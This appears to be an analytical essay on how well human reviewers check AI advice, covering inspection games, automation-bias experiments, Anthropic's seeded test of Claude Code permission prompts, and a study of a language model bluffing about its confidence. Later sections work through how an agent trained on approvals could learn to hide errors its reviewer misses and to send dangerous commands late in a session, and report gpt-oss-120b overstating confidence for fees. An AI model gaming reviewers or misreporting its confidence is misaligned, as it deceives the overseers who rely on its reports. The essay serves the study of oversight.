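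People don't follow the model exactly either. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested the prediction about penalties on 196 people in Leipzig. Some could steal money from each other, and others could pay to inspect them. When the fine rose from 6 to 25 points, inspection should have fallen from 83% to 20% while theft stayed at 50%. Both fell, and theft responded more strongly than inspection. A larger penalty may therefore work better than the example suggests, at least on people. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, varied the inspectors' rewards with 200 participants. Larger rewards reduced theft, as the theory predicts, but also increased inspection, which the theory doesn't predict. Rewarding the reviewer for catches thus worked in both theory and experiment.

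In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) derive the same pattern for two AI models, a solver and an auditor. How often the solver behaves well depends on the auditor's rewards and costs, and how often the auditor checks depends on the solver's. They add that systems that learn by small adjustments generally aren't drawn towards this equilibrium, so they may never settle there.

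One proposed remedy is to keep changing the rewards during training. In an experiment, one copy of a small Qwen model wrote code or declined to, and another copy, the auditor, either wrote a test meant to break the code or let it pass. When a controller switched between eight reward schemes, wrong solutions fell from 62% to 29% of all responses. They stayed at about 60% under two fixed schemes. On a separate set of problems, the rate was 57% with switching and 84% under one of the fixed schemes, but the model trained with switching also declined far more often. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the auditor was an AI rather than a person with other work to do.

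The penalty matters more if the rate of checking is fixed in advance. If the company could bind the manager to check slightly more than 20% of submissions, the agent would do best to submit no bad changes. A penalty of 9 would then cut the necessary rate to just over 10%. The manager can't make this promise credible by herself, because once the agent is honest, every check wastes her time and she is tempted to stop. A commitment to veto at random creates the same temptation. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) tested language-model agents under random audits at a fixed intensity of 0.3 and found that the audits substantially limited misreporting even when the rewards encouraged deception.

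### When the reviewer has evidence of her own

The manager in the example knows nothing about a change until she pays for a check, but a loan officer may already know something that isn't in the file, such as that the applicant's employer is about to close. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen, 2014) studies how such knowledge affects an advisor in yes-or-no decisions, with mortgage approval as one of its cases.

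One of the paper's numerical examples could describe a bank where half of all applicants would repay. The bank gains 1 from lending to someone who repays and loses 1 on anyone who doesn't. The AI's payoff is also -1 for a bad loan, but it is 1.8 for a good one. The AI and the loan officer have separate evidence of equal quality, and each can use it to estimate the probability that the applicant will repay.

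If the AI decided alone, it would lend whenever its evidence put that probability above 36%, since 1.8 × 0.36 is about 0.64. An officer without evidence of her own would approve every loan it recommended, so her power to refuse would make no difference.

Suppose the officer does have evidence and can choose freely. Regardless of the AI's advice, she refuses the loan if her own evidence puts the chance of repayment below 38% and lends if it puts the chance above 88%. The advice affects her decision only between those two values, where her evidence is favourable on average. The AI therefore lowers its standard and recommends everyone above 25%.

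Under a veto, the AI's standard falls further. Garfagnini and colleagues model joint approval, where a loan needs a yes from both sides. A veto works this way if the officer never sees the applicants the AI turns down. With the same numbers, their equations give a standard of 19% for the AI, and the officer approves its recommendations when her own evidence is above 40%. The AI can be less careful because its "yes" has no effect unless her evidence is good too.

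An informed officer therefore learns less from a recommendation than if the AI expected to decide alone. The decisions are still better because they draw on two sources of evidence. The table shows the bank's earnings as a share of what it would earn if it knew exactly who would repay.

| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| AI decides alone, or the officer has no evidence | 46% |
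| Officer ignores the AI | 50% |
| Veto | 57% |
| Free choice after a yes-or-no recommendation | 59% |
| Free choice, with the officer's limits fixed in advance | 61% |
| Officer sees all the AI's evidence | 67% |

Garfagnini and colleagues prove that in this setting the reviewer does better with free choice than with joint approval. In a yes-or-no decision, a veto is equivalent to free choice only if the officer also sees the applicants the AI rejects, so the bank would gain by showing her those applicants.

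The second-to-last improvement in the table comes from the officer committing to follow the AI whenever her own evidence is between 29% and 75%. She ignores some of what she knows, but the AI responds by raising its standard to 34%. As with the promise to keep checking an honest agent, she will be tempted to break this commitment.

### Giving the reviewer a reason to check

In the inspection example, the manager bears the whole loss from a bad change, but an employee usually bears only part of it. If she bore half the loss, catching a bad change would save her 5 instead of 10, and the agent would submit 58% of its bad changes, just as if checking cost twice as much. If she bore less than a third, she would never check.

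*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) also considers people who could work out the answer themselves. Suppose a reviewer values a correct decision at 10 and avoiding the effort of working it out at 1. She will accept the AI's answer unless her own would be more than 10 percentage points more likely to be right. The paper proposes a bonus for independent decisions to offset this.

Motivating a reviewer to check an AI's work by paying her for correct results becomes more expensive as the AI improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) describes a reviewer whose work is wrong only if the AI errs and she misses the error. Suppose a thorough check takes effort she values at €1. If the AI errs one time in ten, checking raises her chance of a correct result by ten percentage points, so a bonus of €10 per correct result is just enough to make her check. If the AI errs one time in a hundred,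 the bonus has to be €100, and she would collect it 99% of the time without checking anything. The paper builds on 2025 work by Bastani and Cachon, who call this the human–AI contracting paradox. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that workers' mistaken beliefs about what an AI can do also affect how much effort they make.

Having the final say can motivate a person to gather information. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model to a company that gives the final say to either an employee or an AI. The AI identifies the company's best project with a fixed probability. The employee has to work to learn what the projects are worth, and she has a favourite. If the AI has the final say, her findings count only when it has found nothing, so she is tempted to make less effort.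 She has more reason to work when the final say is hers, because she gets her favourite if she finds it, and the AI's suggestion is only a fallback.

Suppose the company gets 1 from its best project and 0.9 from the employee's favourite, while she gets 1 from her favourite and 0.5 from the company's. If her cost of effort is half the square of her probability of success, the model gives these results.

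| AI finds the best project | Employee's success rate, if she has the final say | Her success rate, if the AI has it | Company gets, if she has the final say | Company gets, if the AI has it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 75% | 50% | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 80% of the time | 60% | 20% | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| 90% of the time | 55% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.91 |

At first, the company does better by letting the employee keep the final say because it makes her work, even though she uses it to get her own way. As the AI improves, she works less whoever has the final say, and eventually the company does better by giving it to the AI. With no AI, she would always succeed and the company would get 0.90, more than it gets with either of the two weaker AIs. Athey and colleagues conclude that a company might deliberately use a less reliable AI to keep its staff alert. It might even choose one biased towards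 projects the employee dislikes, so that she works harder to avoid them.

The AI in this model has no aims of its own, and its reports are verifiable, so the model explains the reviewer's effort but not the advisor's honesty. The inspection example connects effort to honesty, because anything that makes checking more worthwhile for the reviewer reduces how much the advisor misreports.

Experiments suggest that authority motivates people more than their pay would justify. *The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) found that people in control put in more effort than was in their interest, while many subordinates put in too little. People often kept authority when they would have earned more by handing it over. A manager's wish to keep her veto is therefore weak evidence that the veto is useful.

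### Overriding to look skilled

A reviewer may also reject good advice to impress her employer. Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, models a worker who makes a forecast after seeing an algorithm's. Skilled workers are more accurate than the algorithm and unskilled ones are less accurate, and only the worker knows which kind he is. Ideally, skilled workers would rely on their own judgement and unskilled ones would always follow the algorithm. Weitzner proves that this can never be an equilibrium. If only skilled workers overrode the algorithm, any override would prove the worker's skill, so unskilled workers would start overriding it too.

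In his numerical example, half of the workers are skilled and right 62% of the time, the rest are right 55% of the time, and the algorithm is right 60% of the time. An unskilled worker who disagrees with the algorithm follows it only 1.5% of the time. On average, the workers' forecasts are right 58.5% of the time, which is worse than the algorithm alone and below the 61% of the ideal arrangement.

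The overrides also become less informative. If only skilled workers overrode the algorithm, an override would be right 52% of the time. In equilibrium it is right 48% of the time, so someone who sees an override should still bet on the algorithm. Retraining the algorithm to agree with these workers would make it worse.

This might help explain why, in a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang that Weitzner cites, 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its bail recommendations. Weitzner accepts that the judges may also have made simple mistakes.

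Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested the motive directly by hiring 450 freelancers to categorise images with an AI's help. An evaluator's rating determined who would get a second, better-paid job. For some workers the evaluator saw only their accuracy, and for others also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Workers whose switching was visible switched in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% for those whose switching was private, and their accuracy was lower, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%. They were no better at choosing when to disagree with the AI. They switched less even though they knew the evaluator had been told to judge only their expected accuracy on the same task with the same AI.

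Their worry was partly justified. When returning workers rated each other, they penalised three extra switches to the AI's answer slightly more than one wrong answer, although their own pay depended only on a partner's accuracy. Money isn't necessary for the effect. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) describes an experiment with 220 people in which participants relied on the AI 10% less when they knew that a researcher would go over their use of it in a short video call.

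Reviewers can also be pushed towards approving everything by concern for their reputations. Almog mentions work by Albright suggesting that an algorithm's recommendation can protect a judge's reputation after a visible mistake. A loan officer who approves a bad loan can likewise say that the system recommended it, but she alone is responsible if she refuses a recommended applicant who then prospers at another bank.

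## Judging whether reviewers really use the veto

A bank that wants to know whether its loan officers use their veto will probably look first at how often they approve recommendations. A high approval rate may mean that they are rubber-stamping (approving recommendations without checking them). It may also mean that most recommendations are good. The veto may even be the reason they are good, because it can deter the advisor from sending bad ones, as in the inspection example, where the manager approves 98% of the changes she receives.

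### Two reviewers with the same approval rate

Suppose Ana and Tom each review 1,000 proposals from a coding agent. Each batch contains 30 bad proposals, and both reviewers approve 97% of their batch.

| | Ana | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Bad proposals rejected | 27 of 30 (90%) | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Good proposals rejected | 3 of 970 (0.3%) | 27 of 970 (2.8%) |
| Bad proposals approved | 3 | 27 |

Someone who rejected 3% of proposals at random would catch about one of the 30 bad ones, so Tom does only slightly better than chance. The company might be better off without him. If approving a good change is worth 6 and approving a bad one is worth −10, as in the inspection example, Ana's decisions are worth 5,772 and Tom's 5,388. Approving everything would be worth 5,520, which is more than Tom's total because he blocks nine good changes for every bad one. His veto could still help if it made the agent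 withhold bad changes, but in the inspection example the agent has no reason to withhold them unless the chance of getting caught is at least 20%.

Judging a reviewer therefore takes two numbers: the share of bad proposals she rejects (H) and the share of good proposals she rejects (F). Psychologists combine them using signal detection theory. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the standard formulas:

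d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so Z(50%) is 0 and Z(90%) is 1.28. The first measure, sensitivity (d′), shows how well the reviewer tells bad proposals from good ones. The second, the criterion (c), shows how much evidence she needs before she rejects. Ana's sensitivity is 4.0 and Tom's is 0.6, where 0 would be chance. Ana's criterion is 0.7 and Tom's is 1.6.

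The two measures point to different problems. A reviewer with high sensitivity who rarely rejects anything may only need to hear that she can reject more. That wouldn't help Tom much, because even if he became strict enough to reject 10% of good changes, he would still catch only about a quarter of the bad ones.

Nobody can calculate H in ordinary work, because nobody has a list of the bad proposals that got through. A seeded-error test solves this by inserting proposals known to be bad and counting how many the reviewer catches.

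### Permission prompts in Claude Code

The largest published test of this kind concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In manual mode, it asks the user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

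Most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, as the company acknowledges, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so they are willing to say no. But a plan gives them more to disagree with than a command that lists files, and they may reject one because they prefer a different design.

The 97% also leaves out the decisions that users no longer make. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

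For the seeded test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. Anthropic's automatic classifier, which can approve or block commands in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

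| | Tester rejected | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers would have added little as a second check behind the classifier. Of the 116 commands the classifier allowed, the testers rejected six, or 5%, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. An organisation that puts a person behind an automatic filter therefore can't assume that the person's overall catch rate will hold for the commands the filter misses.

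Testers also did worse as prompts accumulated. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Users in ordinary work reject 3% of all prompts, so by that point the testers were hardly more likely to reject a dangerous command than a user is to reject an average one. The comparison is rough because the testers and users are different people. People who click quickly also reach 50 prompts sooner, which may explain some of the decline. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt.

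Anthropic has an interest in these results, which it published to justify making the classifier the default. It also says users who adopt the classifier get more work done. The testers had no files of their own to lose, so a developer protecting a live database might be more careful. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more alert than usual. Anthropic doesn't report how often they rejected safe commands, so nobody can calculate their sensitivity.

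The classifier's 89% also comes from commands that were meant to look dangerous. Anthropic reports in the earlier post that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. It also warns that the classifier doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The test is good evidence that people overlook even obvious dangers among dozens of routine prompts, but weaker evidence about how well a reviewer would handle a few important decisions a day.

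Anthropic also has some evidence from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

### When bad advice changes a good answer

Researchers who study automation bias often ask people for their own answer first and then show them the automated advice. If someone abandons a correct answer for a wrong recommendation, the advice probably caused the error.

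Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, did this with 28 pathology experts, most of whom had over 15 years of experience. The experts looked at 20 tissue images and estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each. Two weeks later they saw the same images again, this time with an AI's estimate. One DNA sequencing method needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%.

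In 38 of the 560 assisted assessments (7%), an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. In 29 others, correct advice turned a wrong answer into a right one. By this measure, the AI did slightly more harm than good. But the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second limit. Advice can therefore make estimates more accurate on average while pushing some to the wrong side of the threshold that determines what happens to the patient. A bank with a fixed approval threshold could have the same problem.

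The ten-second limit didn't make these reversals more common, as there were 19 with it and 19 without it. But the estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the limit, compared with 19.4 without it.

The experiment had no group that repeated the task without the AI. Experts often disagree about tumour percentages, and some of these 28 would probably have changed their answers after two weeks anyway. The 7% may therefore overstate how many errors the advice caused.

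*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a recommendation that was randomly right or wrong, were told it came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

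In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 20 times out of 516 (3.9%) and the public 143 times out of 1,592 (9.0%). These totals include rounds with correct advice, where this mistake was impossible. In rounds with wrong advice, the rates were an estimated 8.3% and 18.2%, based on the paper's statistical model.

The higher rate may be rational. In the practice rounds, the public identified 52% of aircraft correctly, hardly better than guessing, while the cadets managed 77%. Someone who is guessing loses little by following a system that might be more accurate. But the gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and background in AI. They suggest that the cadets' training may explain it, but they can't show this, since the public took the survey three years earlier and nobody assigned people to West Point at random.

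The cadets also paid more attention to what they were told about the advisor. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when told it had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when told testing was still under way. For the public, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. Reviewers can therefore use what they know about an advisor's reliability, but they may not do so without training.

### What makes reviewers accept too much

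The effort of correcting an error can discourage people from reporting it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check ten greenhouse gas figures, supposedly extracted by an AI, against tables from company reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures than those who didn't. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use this experiment as a leading example of automation bias.

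A participant might have noticed the error and accepted the figure anyway to avoid the extra step. Unlike the effort of checking in the inspection example, this effort comes after the error has been found. A bank creates the same incentive if it asks officers to write a justification for every refusal but lets them approve with a click. A seeded test in the bank would then count errors as missed when officers had noticed but not reported them, and training officers to find errors would help little.

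Beck and colleagues also varied the quality of the first three suggestions and offered some participants a bonus for accuracy, which had no consistent effect. Participants' attitudes to AI, surveyed a week earlier, were the best predictor of performance, ahead of age and other demographic characteristics. Sceptics found more errors and were more accurate overall, while people who favoured automation accepted more wrong figures. The experiment didn't assign these attitudes, so it can't show that making people more sceptical would improve their work. Scepticism might also help less with a very accurate AI, because there would be few errors to find and many good recommendations to reject by mistake.

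A recommendation can lower people's standard of evidence without changing their accuracy. Benk and Miller gave 290 people in Britain sets of 16 words and asked whether a certain theme was present. Some had no help, and others saw a recommendation, with or without an explanation, from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Another group got no recommendation but could explore the evidence with the AI's help.

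Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before saying that the theme was there. Their criterion was lower than the unaided group's by 0.19 with a bare recommendation and by 0.34 when it came with an explanation. For example, someone with a sensitivity of 2 and the unaided group's criterion of 1.16 would find 44% of the themes that were present and report 1.5% of those that weren't. Lowering her criterion by 0.34 would raise these figures to 57% and 3.4%. If the same thing happened at the bank, officers would approve loans on weaker evidence, and this might not show up in their overall accuracy.

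The group without recommendations kept about the same criterion as people who had no help. They also took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who got only a recommendation.

Benk and Miller conclude that expertise gives no protection, because participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but a similar criterion. The participants were members of the public, so this is weak evidence about professionals. It also doesn't directly show whether recommendations affected knowledgeable people less. In the pathology study, experts with more years of experience did rely less on the AI.

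### Reviewers who go their own way

Many American courts use risk scores to predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. Judges see the score and are then free to make their own decision. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research and find no sign that judges rely on the scores too much.

The best evidence comes from the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who received a tool's recommendation followed it 70% of the time. Judges will often agree with a recommendation that they would have reached anyway, so the agreement rate is weak evidence of influence without a comparison group. In this trial, judges released people who went on to offend, and restricted people who didn't, about as often whether or not they saw the recommendation.

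Three of the studies in the review found that judges frequently overrode the tools. One of them, by Stevenson and Doleac, followed sentencing in Virginia and found that the recommendations lost influence over time. If judges had increasingly been rubber-stamping the recommendations, that influence should have grown.

A reviewer who overrides often may still override badly. The study of bail judges by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang also examined what distinguished the few judges whose overrides did better than the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release defendants who faced violent charges or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The unsuccessful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct. In Virginia, departures from the recommendation tended to mean longer sentences for Black defendants. Using the veto can therefore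 add the reviewer's own bias to the decision.

Judges resist advice that other reviewers accept, perhaps because they hear the case themselves, learn facts that the score leaves out, and decide in public under their own names. Another possible reason is that the scores are not very accurate. One review rated pretrial tools between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A more accurate system may get less scrutiny. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with systems that were always highly accurate than with systems whose accuracy varied. No study has separated these explanations, so the court results may not apply to a loan officer who has ten minutes to review a summary page.

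The pathologists also resisted advice, moving to the AI's side of the 25% line in only 67 of 560 assessments. Rosbach and colleagues describe them as reluctant to accept advice that contradicted their first answer, whether the advice was right or wrong.

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and the public both rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make this error far more common than automation bias. This figure is probably much too high. Participants had a little over two easy rounds with AI advice on average, or about 520 for the 236 cadets. The paper's total for cadets is 516, so it seems to include nearly all of those rounds. If so, someone who was right at first and kept her answer after the AI agreed would count as having rejected correct advice.

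Hotel managers can appear to defer to an algorithm or to resist it, depending on the measure. Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied nine hotels that buy price recommendations from a software company. The recommended price for a given room and date changed about once a week, but managers changed the actual price only once every 35 days on average. When they did change it, they copied the recommended price exactly 84% of the time. If the recommendation had moved by at least 10%, they copied it 95% of the time. When they set a price by hand, they passed on only about 72% of the recommended change.

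Copying a recommended price takes one click, while setting one by hand means opening another screen and typing. Most often, the managers did nothing, which left the old price in place and in effect vetoed most recommendations. The paper estimates that losses from wrong prices were only 1 to 2% lower than if the managers had never changed a price. Letting the algorithm set every price would have cut those losses by 4 to 36%, depending on the hotel, mostly because prices would have changed more often.

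### Running a seeded-error test

These results vary too much for an organisation to assume its own reviewers will catch errors at the rate found in another study. Bengio and colleagues mention that organisations could test their employees with "reliance drills". In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest planting known errors ("canaries") in an agent's output and giving reviewers who miss them a break or more training.

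A small test can reveal only large differences. If a reviewer catches 3 of 30 planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%. A test of that size can distinguish Tom from Ana, but it can't show whether Tom has improved from 10% to 20%. A bank would need about 250 planted errors to measure a catch rate of around 20% to within five percentage points. It would probably have to pool results from many officers, as Anthropic did with one dangerous command per tester.

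The planted errors also have to resemble the ones that matter. A loan for €900,000 when the limit is €100,000 would test whether the officer looks at the screen, but not whether she would notice that the summary omits a second mortgage. To test that, the bank could take a real file, remove the mortgage from the summary and see whether she asks about other debts. If she approved the loan, the bank would have to intercept it.

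A bank should report results separately for each type of error and for different points in the working day. Anthropic's average of 13.6% hides the difference between 17% and 5%. The bank also needs to know how often officers reject good recommendations, or it might mistake a general reluctance to lend for vigilance. It could have someone else read the full files for a random sample of refusals. This would provide a second opinion but not proof, because the bank never sees whether refused applicants would have repaid the loan.

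Ordinary records can also show signs of weak review, and these are easier to collect than results from a seeded test. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, reviews that take no longer when the material is more complicated, and reviewers who stop asking for more information. Any of these could have an innocent explanation, such as an experienced officer having become faster, so they are better for deciding where to run a seeded test than for judging an individual. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could misuse the data in performance reviews.

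### What the advisor learns from the errors reviewers miss

A reviewer's habits matter more if the advisor can adapt to them. The hotel study comes closest to showing this in the field. Garcia and colleagues couldn't inspect the pricing algorithm, but their model of the data implies that it exaggerated its private information about prices by a factor of about 1.2, with estimates for individual hotels between 1.05 and 1.5. Suppose the right price has risen by 10%. An algorithm that exaggerates by a factor of 1.2 recommends a 12% increase, which is more likely to get the manager's attention. If she copies it, the price ends up 2 points too high, but it would stay 10 points too low if she ignored a more modest recommendation.

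The exaggeration arises because changing a price takes up the manager's time but requires nothing of the algorithm. It doesn't come from different aims, since the software company and the hotel both want more revenue. By responding mainly to large changes, the manager rewards the company for recommending them.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar loop for AI agents, though they argue for it rather than measure it. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, the agent will learn to produce more of it. This makes review even harder, and the approvals become a worse guide to quality.

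The same thing can happen with specific errors. Suppose a coding agent's 1,000 proposals include 10 that delete a failing test and 20 that hide a failure by suppressing the error message. The manager searches for deleted tests and catches 80% of them, but she catches only 10% of the suppressed errors, so she catches 10 of the 30 bad proposals overall. As in the inspection example, the agent scores 1 for a bad change she approves, −4 for one she catches and 0 for one it withholds.

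| Type of bad change | Manager catches | Agent's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted test | 80% | 0.2 − 3.2 = −3.0 |
| Suppressed error | 10% | 0.9 − 0.4 = +0.5 |

Training on these scores will teach the agent to stop deleting tests and to continue suppressing errors. If it also learns to suppress errors where it used to delete tests, all 30 bad proposals will be of the type she tends to miss, and she will catch three. Her catch rate will fall from a third to a tenth, although she reviews exactly as she did before. Her approval rate will rise, which the company might take as a sign that the agent has improved.

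An agent could learn when to send a bad proposal in the same way. Suppose it scored 1 for a dangerous command that got through and −10 for one that was caught. Suppose also that reviewers behaved like Anthropic's testers, who caught 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after 50 prompts. A dangerous command would then score −0.87 on average early in the session and +0.45 after 50 prompts, so training would favour leaving dangerous commands until late. Nothing in Anthropic's data suggests that Claude does this, and the dangerous prompts in the test didn't come from Claude.

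A company can prevent the most direct form of this learning by not training the agent on approvals. But if it chooses between versions of the agent by their approval rates, it will still tend to pick the one whose errors its reviewers miss.

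## Testing whether an AI advisor distorts its reports

Training or selecting an AI by approvals gives it an incentive to misreport, but doesn't prove that it does. In October 2026, Arghal and colleagues gave a language model a reason to exaggerate and measured how often it did. In their Confidence Game, a coding agent states its confidence before an engineer decides whether to use the agent.

### The engineer's choice

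The engineer has two tasks, one after the other, and each is worth 1 to her if finished. She can do a task herself, which always works but takes effort she values at 0.50, or pay the agent a fee of 0.10 to try it. Doing the task herself leaves her with 0.50, while delegating leaves her, on average, with the agent's chance of success minus 0.10, so she should delegate whenever that chance is above 60%. Her choice works like a veto because she can only accept the agent's offer or fall back on doing the task herself.

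The agent succeeds at 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones. It sees whether its task is easy or hard, then reports high or low confidence. It keeps the fee even if it fails, but earns nothing if the engineer does the task herself.

She doesn't know whether the agent is honest or strategic. An honest agent reports the truth, while a strategic one reports whatever will earn it the most in fees. She also doesn't know how able it is. Four tasks in five are easy for an able agent, but only one in five for a less able one. If she delegates, she sees whether the agent succeeds and revises her opinion of its honesty and ability. If she does the task herself, she never finds out how the agent would have done.

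### Why honest reporting unravels

Suppose the engineer thinks the agent is equally likely to be honest or strategic, and equally likely to be able or unable. Suppose also that she believes every report in the first round, and that the agent gets a hard task.

If the agent admits that the task is hard, the human does it herself. Less able agents get hard tasks four times as often as able ones, so her estimate of the chance that this agent is able falls from 50% to 20%, which is too low for her to use it in the second round.

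If the agent claims high confidence instead, it collects the fee, and her estimate rises to 80%. It will probably fail, but that won't hurt its reputation. She believes the report, so she thinks the task was easy, and every kind of agent fails at 15% of easy tasks. She therefore blames the failure on bad luck and hires the agent again. Since the agent earns two fees by bluffing and none by telling the truth, honest reporting can't be an equilibrium.

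If the engineer instead thinks strategic agents always claim high confidence, one failure cuts her estimate of the probability that the agent is honest from 50% to 13%, and she stops using it. Admitting low confidence now protects the second fee, because she thinks only honest agents do so. Bluffing on a hard task earns the first fee but loses the second 85% of the time. The agent therefore gains from bluffing only if it puts more than about 46% of its total weight on the first round.

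An agent that cares more about the second round bluffs on some hard tasks and admits that others are hard. With these starting beliefs, the formulas give a bluffing rate of 65%. The agent can't stop bluffing altogether, because the engineer would then go back to blaming failures on bad luck. If its reputation is strong enough to survive a failure, the agent bluffs on every hard task, however much it cares about the second round.

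### What a rejection hides

When the engineer rejects the agent, she doesn't see how it would have performed. An agent that expects to fail can therefore avoid giving evidence of failure by getting itself rejected. This does no harm when the task is hard, since the engineer should do it herself. But Arghal and colleagues show that an agent may also say it can't do easy tasks. This can happen only if the engineer thinks most agents are strategic, and so takes low confidence as at least as good a sign as high confidence.

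Something similar could happen at the bank. Suppose the vendor worries about losing its contract if too many loans go bad. Its AI could describe every borderline applicant as a poor risk, and the officer would refuse them. The loans she approved would have an excellent repayment record, but it wouldn't show that many of the refused applicants were sound. Under full delegation, the engineer would see how the agent did on every task, but she would also suffer the consequences of every failure.

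### How a language model played the game

Arghal and colleagues gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. In the prompt, they explained the game, told the model it was a strategic and able agent, and gave its exact chance of success on the task. They varied the engineer's beliefs and the weight on each round, and collected about 4,000 reports.

The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail, but falsely reported low confidence on less than 2% of easy tasks. Poor self-knowledge can't explain this overstatement, because the model had access to the true probability of success.

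The model bluffed 72% of the time in situations where the theory predicts that an agent will always bluff. It wrote down what it expected to earn from each report, and when the two amounts differed, it chose the report with the higher amount in 95% of cases. Its mistakes were in predicting the engineer. On average, it gave her a 68% chance of accepting a claim of high confidence in situations where she was certain to accept it. It also allowed for damage to its reputation where no failure could have caused any. A model that predicted her better might have bluffed more.

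The 56% rate depends on the wording of the prompt, and four other versions gave rates between 62% and 86%. A sixth version didn't state what the engineer wanted, and the model often treated being dishonest as having to report the opposite of the truth. It then said it couldn't do easy tasks, and so lost the fee. Arghal and colleagues excluded that version from their results, but it suggests that the model was partly acting out the label it had been given. The main prompt also stated that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth, a hint that a deployed advisor wouldn't normally get.

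In a second experiment, the model estimated its own chances of success. It answered 478 multiple-choice mathematics questions, some of them several times, first with no mention of a game and then as a strategic agent in the first round.

| 1,088 pairs of answers | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Share of answers correct | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy | 0.096 | 0.192 |
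| Average confidence when right, minus average when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Share correct when confidence was at least 0.9 | 0.868 | 0.740 |

The gap between confidence and accuracy doubled. Accuracy fell by 6.1 percentage points and confidence rose by 3.5, so nearly two thirds of the increase came from worse answers. Nobody knows why the answers got worse, though the game may simply have distracted the model. Arghal and colleagues tried shortening the game prompt, raising the limit on answer length, and removing the instruction to reason about the engineer, but accuracy still fell by about six points each time.

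The drop from 0.285 to 0.139 is better evidence of distorted reporting. In the game, the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only half as well as in the plain version, and more than half of its reports were exactly 1. For questions where it reported less than 60% confidence in the plain version, it reported at least 60% in the game 65% of the time. Some of those changes may be due to chance, since the model can report a different confidence each time it is asked the same question.

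### What the distortion costs the user

Arghal and colleagues calculate that an engineer who takes the reports at face value loses 68% of what she could have gained from an honest agent. Of that loss, 71% comes from information that the reports no longer contain, so she could not recover it however sceptically she read them.

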